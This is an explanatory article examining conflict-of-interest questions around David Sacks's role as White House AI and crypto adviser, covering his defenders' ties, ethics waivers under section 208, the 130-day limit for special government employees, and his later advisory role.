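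On 30 November Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared Sacks to citizens who "selflessly volunteered for government service" in dangerous times and took only "a dollar a day". He seems to have meant the "dollar-a-year men", business executives who worked for the US government for token pay during the two world wars. The comparison is unlucky because many of them stayed on their companies' payrolls, and in 1942 a Senate committee led by Harry Truman criticised the arrangement for creating conflicts of interest.

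Elon Musk echoed Andreessen that evening, according to emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025), a hostile blog post that links to Musk's reply without quoting it. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) also lists Musk among the defenders. The main accounts of the episode do not quote Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who often joins such arguments.

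Benioff also argued that criticising Sacks helps America's rivals. He called the article "almost strategic sabotage" and warned that while Americans bicker, "our rivals are studying David's every move". He did not explain what a rival could gain from a newspaper's analysis of public ethics filings. He also assumed that Sacks's policies strengthen the country, which was part of the dispute. The Times had reported that some White House officials feared the Emirati chip deal would give China access to the technology.

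Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management came closest to answering the article. He argued that America could not lead in AI "without American investors in AI doing well". That amounts to accepting that the policies enrich investors and saying it doesn't matter. It's a reasonable defence of the policies, but it doesn't explain why the person advising on them should be one of those investors.

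Most of the other posts vouched for Sacks's character or ability. Ryan Mac, one of the five reporters, complained to The Verge that "no one's really engaging with the material of this article". Mac was defending his own work, but his complaint fits the posts that news outlets quoted.

The defenders were also far from disinterested:

- Altman's company and Andreessen's firm had lobbied for months for federal action against state AI laws. Trump signed an order to that effect, which Sacks had helped to shape, on 11 December.
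- Benioff is a longtime friend who has appeared on "All-In", and Sacks was a special guest at Salesforce's conference in October 2025.
- Musk worked with Sacks at PayPal, and Sacks invested in his rocket company, SpaceX.
- David Marcus, who scoffed at "incompetent technocrats", is a former president of PayPal and runs a bitcoin payments company.
- Zach Witkoff, who praised Sacks for "helping advance the ball forward on AI and Crypto", co-founded World Liberty Financial, whose stablecoin falls under the kind of law Sacks promoted.

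These ties make the praise poor evidence about Sacks's ethics, even if it was sincere, because the people who gave it had good reason to praise him whether or not he had behaved well.

Some commentators suspected that Sacks had organised the response. He denied it on the podcast, calling the support "grassroots and authentic", and said he had asked his co-hosts to keep quiet so as not to draw attention to the story. The timing of the posts partly supports his denial. X numbers posts by time, and the numbers in emptywheel's links show that Marcus posted about two hours before Sacks did, though they could still have coordinated privately. Sacks also drew attention to the story himself, spending the day resharing his friends' complaints about the Times, according to SFGate.

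Newcomer found the flattery more troubling than anything in the article. When Sacks reposted Altman's message, he joked that he was "still waiting" for one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose approach to AI regulation Sacks has often attacked. Because Sacks was advising the president on AI policy, an executive could reasonably have wondered whether staying silent would hurt their company, though no one has shown that he rewarded or punished a company over its response.

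### The White House and Steve Bannon

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Times that Sacks had addressed potential conflicts and was "an invaluable asset for President Trump's agenda". She said he had stayed out of matters affecting his finances until he sold the conflicting asset or received a waiver. This is more specific than any defence the executives offered, but it covers only his first months, because he received both waivers in March 2025. The Emirati talks, the GENIUS Act's passage and the AI Action Plan all came later.

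The White House added that Sacks had sold or begun selling "over 99 percent" of the holdings that might raise a concern. This can be true even though he kept hundreds of technology investments, because the figure excludes holdings that officials had decided were not a concern. Coverage in the two weeks after publication contains no quotes about the article from Trump or Vice President Vance.

Others in Trump's camp were hostile. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told the Times that "the tech bros are out of control" and were leading the White House down "the road to perdition". The reporters presented him as a critic of Sacks's ethics, but within two weeks he told NPR that the conflicts were not his main objection. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he said. He had just been at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, lobbying against Sacks's policies. Bannon wanted AI companies to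 pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understood the risks better, and complained that a nail salon faces ten times as many regulations as AI companies do.

His remark lends some support to Sacks's claim on the podcast that his opponents were trying to "criminalize policy disagreements", since at least one prominent critic in the article cared more about Sacks's policies than his investments. But Bannon also feared that the two would overlap if the AI boom collapsed and the industry asked for a taxpayer bailout. Sacks had called loudly for the government to step in when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", then warned a few weeks later that a reversal in AI investment "would risk recession".

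## Whether ethics waivers settle the conflict of interest

Sacks's best formal answer to the Times was that he had followed the rules. He had disclosed his holdings, sold those that ethics officials wanted him to sell, and obtained written waivers for the rest. If the waivers are valid, he probably broke no criminal law by working on AI and crypto policy. But a waiver only lifts a legal prohibition. The official still owns the investments, and his decisions can change their value.

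### What the statute forbids

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code is the criminal conflict-of-interest law, and it applies to special government employees as well as permanent staff. It bars executive branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer count as the official's own, so Sacks had to consider Craft's holdings too. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if the president makes the decision. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the money influenced the advice. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

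A lot depends on what counts as a "particular matter". The Office of Government Ethics' regulations apply the term to decisions focused on specific people or companies, or on a "discrete and identifiable class" of them, but not to broad policy affecting a large and diverse group. In the regulations' health care example, a plan to reform the whole system is not a particular matter, but a rule limiting prescription drug prices is, because it is aimed at drug companies.

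By that standard, the statute doesn't cover a general goal of American leadership in AI. It probably covers the GENIUS Act, because the act regulates stablecoin issuers, and it would certainly cover an Army contract for Anduril, because the contract concerns one named company. The AI Action Plan is harder to classify because it combined sweeping goals with narrower recommendations. The law therefore restricts officials least when they work on broad policy, so Sacks, who had small stakes in hundreds of companies, could in principle have helped nearly all of them at once without a waiver.

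Where the statute does apply, officials can ask whoever appointed them for a waiver, but they must first disclose the interest in full. The appointing official can grant it only after deciding in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's service. The regulations set no limit on the size of the interest, but they suggest weighing its dollar value, its share of the person's wealth, the sensitivity of the matter and the government's need for that person.

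### What Sacks sold and what he kept

White House counsel David Warrington issued the crypto waiver on 5 March 2025. According to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, it covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for the industry as a whole. That would include a stablecoin law but not a decision about BitGo alone.

By then, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto investments, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. The Daily Hodl (2025) lists shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood and stakes in crypto funds among the sales. Sacks had also begun selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds in case they later bought crypto assets.

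Sacks kept stakes in private crypto companies through Craft, and such stakes are hard to sell quickly. White House lawyers put them at under 3.8% of his total investment assets and judged them insubstantial, but did not publish the total. Shontell gives his estimated net worth as $2 billion. If his investment assets were about that large, 3.8% of them would be $76 million.

For comparison, the ethics regulations let an official work on industry-wide rules without a waiver if their publicly traded shares in the affected companies are worth no more than $50,000 in total. Sacks's private stakes could not have qualified for that exemption at any size, but the difference in amounts shows how much a waiver decision can depend on measuring an interest against its owner's wealth. That approach makes some sense, because $76 million matters less to a billionaire than to almost anyone else, but a policy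 that raised the value of such a stake by 10% would still be worth $7.6 million to its owner.

The White House granted the AI waiver the same month but, as Axios (2025) reported, did not post it online until mid-June. In the meantime, Sacks negotiated the Emirati chip deal before the public could see what he had permission to do. The delay may help explain why the Times's reporters asked whether he had worked on AI without clearance.

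Sacks was selling his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI but kept 11 holdings that White House lawyers labelled "A.I. Interests" in the AI waiver. The other 438 of the 449 holdings that the Times tied to AI were in companies classed as software or hardware makers, and 41 of those companies had "AI" in their names.

White House lawyers justified this by writing that AI did not yet play a material part in the core business of many of the software companies. They added that many were "likely to at some point in the future", The New York Times reported. This is the weakest part of the waiver, because the lawyers relied on a distinction they expected to fade as AI adoption grew, and Sacks's job was to speed up that adoption.

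### What the ethics office decided

The record does not support everything Sacks said about the Office of Government Ethics. According to Michigan Public, he said the office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. But the office cannot approve this kind of waiver. The White House decides whether to grant one, and must consult the office when practicable and send it a copy.

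The crypto waiver follows that division of labour. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, quoted it in a May 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). White House lawyers wrote that they had consulted the ethics office but that the decision was "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. Warren complained that this left unclear whether the office had supported or opposed the waiver. She asked what the office had recommended and whether the White House had taken its advice.

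Sacks's claim that the office found no conflicts is also hard to reconcile with the waivers. An official needs a waiver only if he has a financial interest that would otherwise bar him from the work. Warren noted that the White House had acknowledged Sacks's power to affect the value of his own investments. Sacks's spokeswoman was more careful, saying the office had determined that he should sell stakes in some types of AI company but not others. The office could have decided that without concluding that the remaining stakes posed no conflict. Sacks may have been thinking of the 438 software and hardware companies, which the White House did not treat as AI interests.

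The office's independence was in doubt too. Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director about a month before the crypto waiver, and when Warren wrote in May, the acting director was Jamieson Greer, also Trump's trade representative. Career staff do much of the office's work, so these facts don't show that it gave bad advice, but they do make its approval, if it gave any, less reassuring.

### How "over 99 percent" can leave 449 stakes

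The White House's claim that Sacks had sold or started selling "over 99 percent" of his conflicting holdings seems to clash with the Times's count of 449 remaining AI-related stakes. The advocacy group Public Citizen set the Times's number against Sacks's claim to have sold most of his AI assets, as if one disproved the other, in Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*. But both can be true. Consider an investor with this portfolio, in which the dollar values are invented:

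| Holdings | Number | Value | Do ethics lawyers see a conflict? | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 3 | $200 million | Yes | Sold |
| AI start-ups | 11 | $1 million | Yes | Kept under a waiver |
| Software and hardware companies that offer AI | 438 | $150 million | No | Kept |

The lawyers count $201 million of the investor's holdings as conflicts, and he has sold $200 million of that, or 99.5%. But he has sold his stakes in only 3 of the 14 companies involved, or 21%. A reporter who counts every company offering AI finds that he still has 449 stakes and has sold 57% of his AI-related holdings by value.

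The White House's phrase almost certainly refers to value rather than number, though it doesn't specify. If the 11 "A.I. Interests" were less than 1% of the conflicting holdings by number, Sacks would have had to sell or start selling more than 1,089 others. The 3.8% in the crypto waiver is also based on value, as a share of his investment assets.

The 99% figure is probably accurate, and it is good evidence that Sacks gave up his largest conflicts. The lawyers left out the other 438 companies, and whether that mattered depends on what those stakes are worth, which is not public.

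### Counting to 130 days

Sacks's status also depended on a 130-day limit. Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to him on 17 September 2025 to ask whether he had passed it. They calculated that his 130th day would have been 29 May 2025 if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration on 20 January, or 25 July if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

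The White House counted only the days Sacks did his government job, which is the right method in principle because the limit applies to days of service. The dates in the letter are the earliest he could have reached the limit under each assumption, and they do not show that he broke it.

The harder problem is what counts as a day of work. Under the ethics office's guidance, an unpaid official has to count any day on which he does more than trivial government work, wherever he does it. Sacks had said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of the 260 weekdays in a year is 130, exactly the limit. If he also took substantial White House calls on one California day a week, he would reach 182. The lawmakers asked for a list of the days he had worked and whether he did official business while in California. No such list was public when they wrote.

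Going over the limit would not have automatically cancelled his status. The ethics office's test is how many days the government expects someone to serve, so a person does not become a regular employee just because an honest estimate turns out too low. But an agency can't keep making the same low estimate, and a colleague had reportedly said that Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

If Sacks had lost his status as a special government employee, he could not have continued to be paid by Craft, because full-time presidential appointees generally can't earn income from outside work. His position under section 208 would have stayed the same, since it covers both special and regular employees. But a long stay would have weakened the White House lawyers' reasoning in the crypto waiver, where they noted that officials like Sacks serve only "on a temporary basis".

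### Is the conflict a price worth paying?

Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, accepted that Sacks and his friends would gain if he did his job well. She called that risk "probably a small price to pay" for competence. As an example of the alternative, she cited Orrin Hatch, the 84-year-old senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money. Sacks told her that Washington has too many think-tank intellectuals with "little real-world experience" of technology.

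Sacks's defenders have a point about expertise, but a president can choose from many people besides Sacks and Hatch, including engineers and former executives with fewer investments. Shontell also made her argument conditional on officials practising "radical transparency", and Sacks didn't meet that condition. The public still doesn't know the value of the stakes he kept, the dates of his sales or the number of days he worked.

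Tax law gives Sacks a better argument than either of them made. Regular executive-branch employees who sell assets to resolve a conflict can get a certificate that lets them postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in permitted assets such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds, but special government employees can't. Congress could extend the certificates to them, perhaps in exchange for stricter rules on what they must sell, which would partly address the worry about driving investors away.

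Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR that the waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". In the broadcast version, by Allyn (2025), she called the AI waiver "basically carte blanche" to influence policy that might have an enormous effect on Sacks's finances.

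Clark's criticism of the analysis is persuasive, particularly for the software companies. The comparison with a pardon is fair in practice, since prosecutors would struggle to charge an official for work that the White House had approved in writing. But the crypto waiver did not cover decisions about individual companies, and a waiver gives little protection to someone who hides assets. Clark also said the waivers "were aimed at enabling Sacks to profit", but the documents can't prove that motive.

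Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign and on Congress to investigate whether he had improperly benefited. Jon Golinger, who wrote an earlier Public Citizen report on special government employees, wanted the law behind the category "radically reformed or eliminated entirely". Abolishing the category would also affect the scientists and doctors who sit on federal advisory panels for a few days a year. A narrower reform, such as barring temporary officials from leading policy on industries they invest in, would address cases like this one without affecting the panels. Sacks needed waivers because the main anti-corruption law applied to him, so Public Citizen was wrong to suggest that his status had simply exempted him from such laws.

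Sacks also criticized the other side's funding. In November 2025, before the Times story appeared, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in funding for work on AI risk to a few wealthy donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many of the donors belong. Adelstein said that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it", and that most people worry about job loss or cheating anyway.

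A month earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would favour it over competitors. The investor Reid Hoffman defended the company as "one of the good guys", and Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in it. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic too. Those interests are a reason for caution about the donors' arguments, just as the interests of Sacks's friends are with theirs. But Sacks was helping to run the government as a White House adviser to the president, while the donors could only try to persuade it. Conflict-of-interest law exists because of that difference.

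### After the White House job

Sacks gave up the adviser post in March 2026. *US Crypto Czar Steps Down, Transitions to Broader Advisory Role* (McDonald, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg he had reached the 130-day limit. He had held the job for 14 months, but the limit applies to any 365-day period, so his explanation is true only if he had done government work on about half of the business days in the previous year. That is consistent with the schedule he announced at the start, but outsiders cannot confirm it without a list of the days he worked.

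He stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel that writes reports and recommendations for the president. He had already held the position for about a year, although Unlock Blockchain and other outlets presented it as a new role with a wider remit. Warren had addressed him as the council's chair in a March 2025 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website. Revolving Door Project counted 12 industry executives or venture capitalists among the council's 13 members.

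The rules for such a panel are looser. Outside members usually serve as special government employees, so section 208 still applies to them. But the government can waive it by certifying that its need for a member's services outweighs the potential conflict, without having to find that the interest is insubstantial. Members may also work on industry-wide matters that affect their outside employer, but they still need a waiver or another exemption for shares they own. No new waiver for Sacks has become public, and it is unclear whether his earlier ones cover his work on the council.

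Sacks remained influential after leaving the job. In May 2026 Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI after Sacks relayed the industry's concerns, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* (2026). A month later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Section 208 governs what people do as officials, so if Sacks was speaking to Trump as a private citizen, the statute did not apply and he could lobby for his own investments without a waiver.

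On 16 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had "privately researched" whether Sacks "could personally profit" from blocking AI regulation. Kaloi's (2026) summary of the story, *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks*, includes no findings from the research and no reply from Sacks. The officials may have had their own motives, because some of them wanted more scrutiny of AI and Sacks was in their way. Still, their research suggests that the waivers had not settled the matter even inside the administration that issued them.

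Sacks was arguing publicly against new rules at the time. The day before the report, he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that political actors had an incentive to amplify it before the midterm elections. He also suggested that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about human extinction, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). On 14 September, Trump had said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". Hours later he phoned in to a live "All-In" event, where Sacks was on stage with Jensen Huang.
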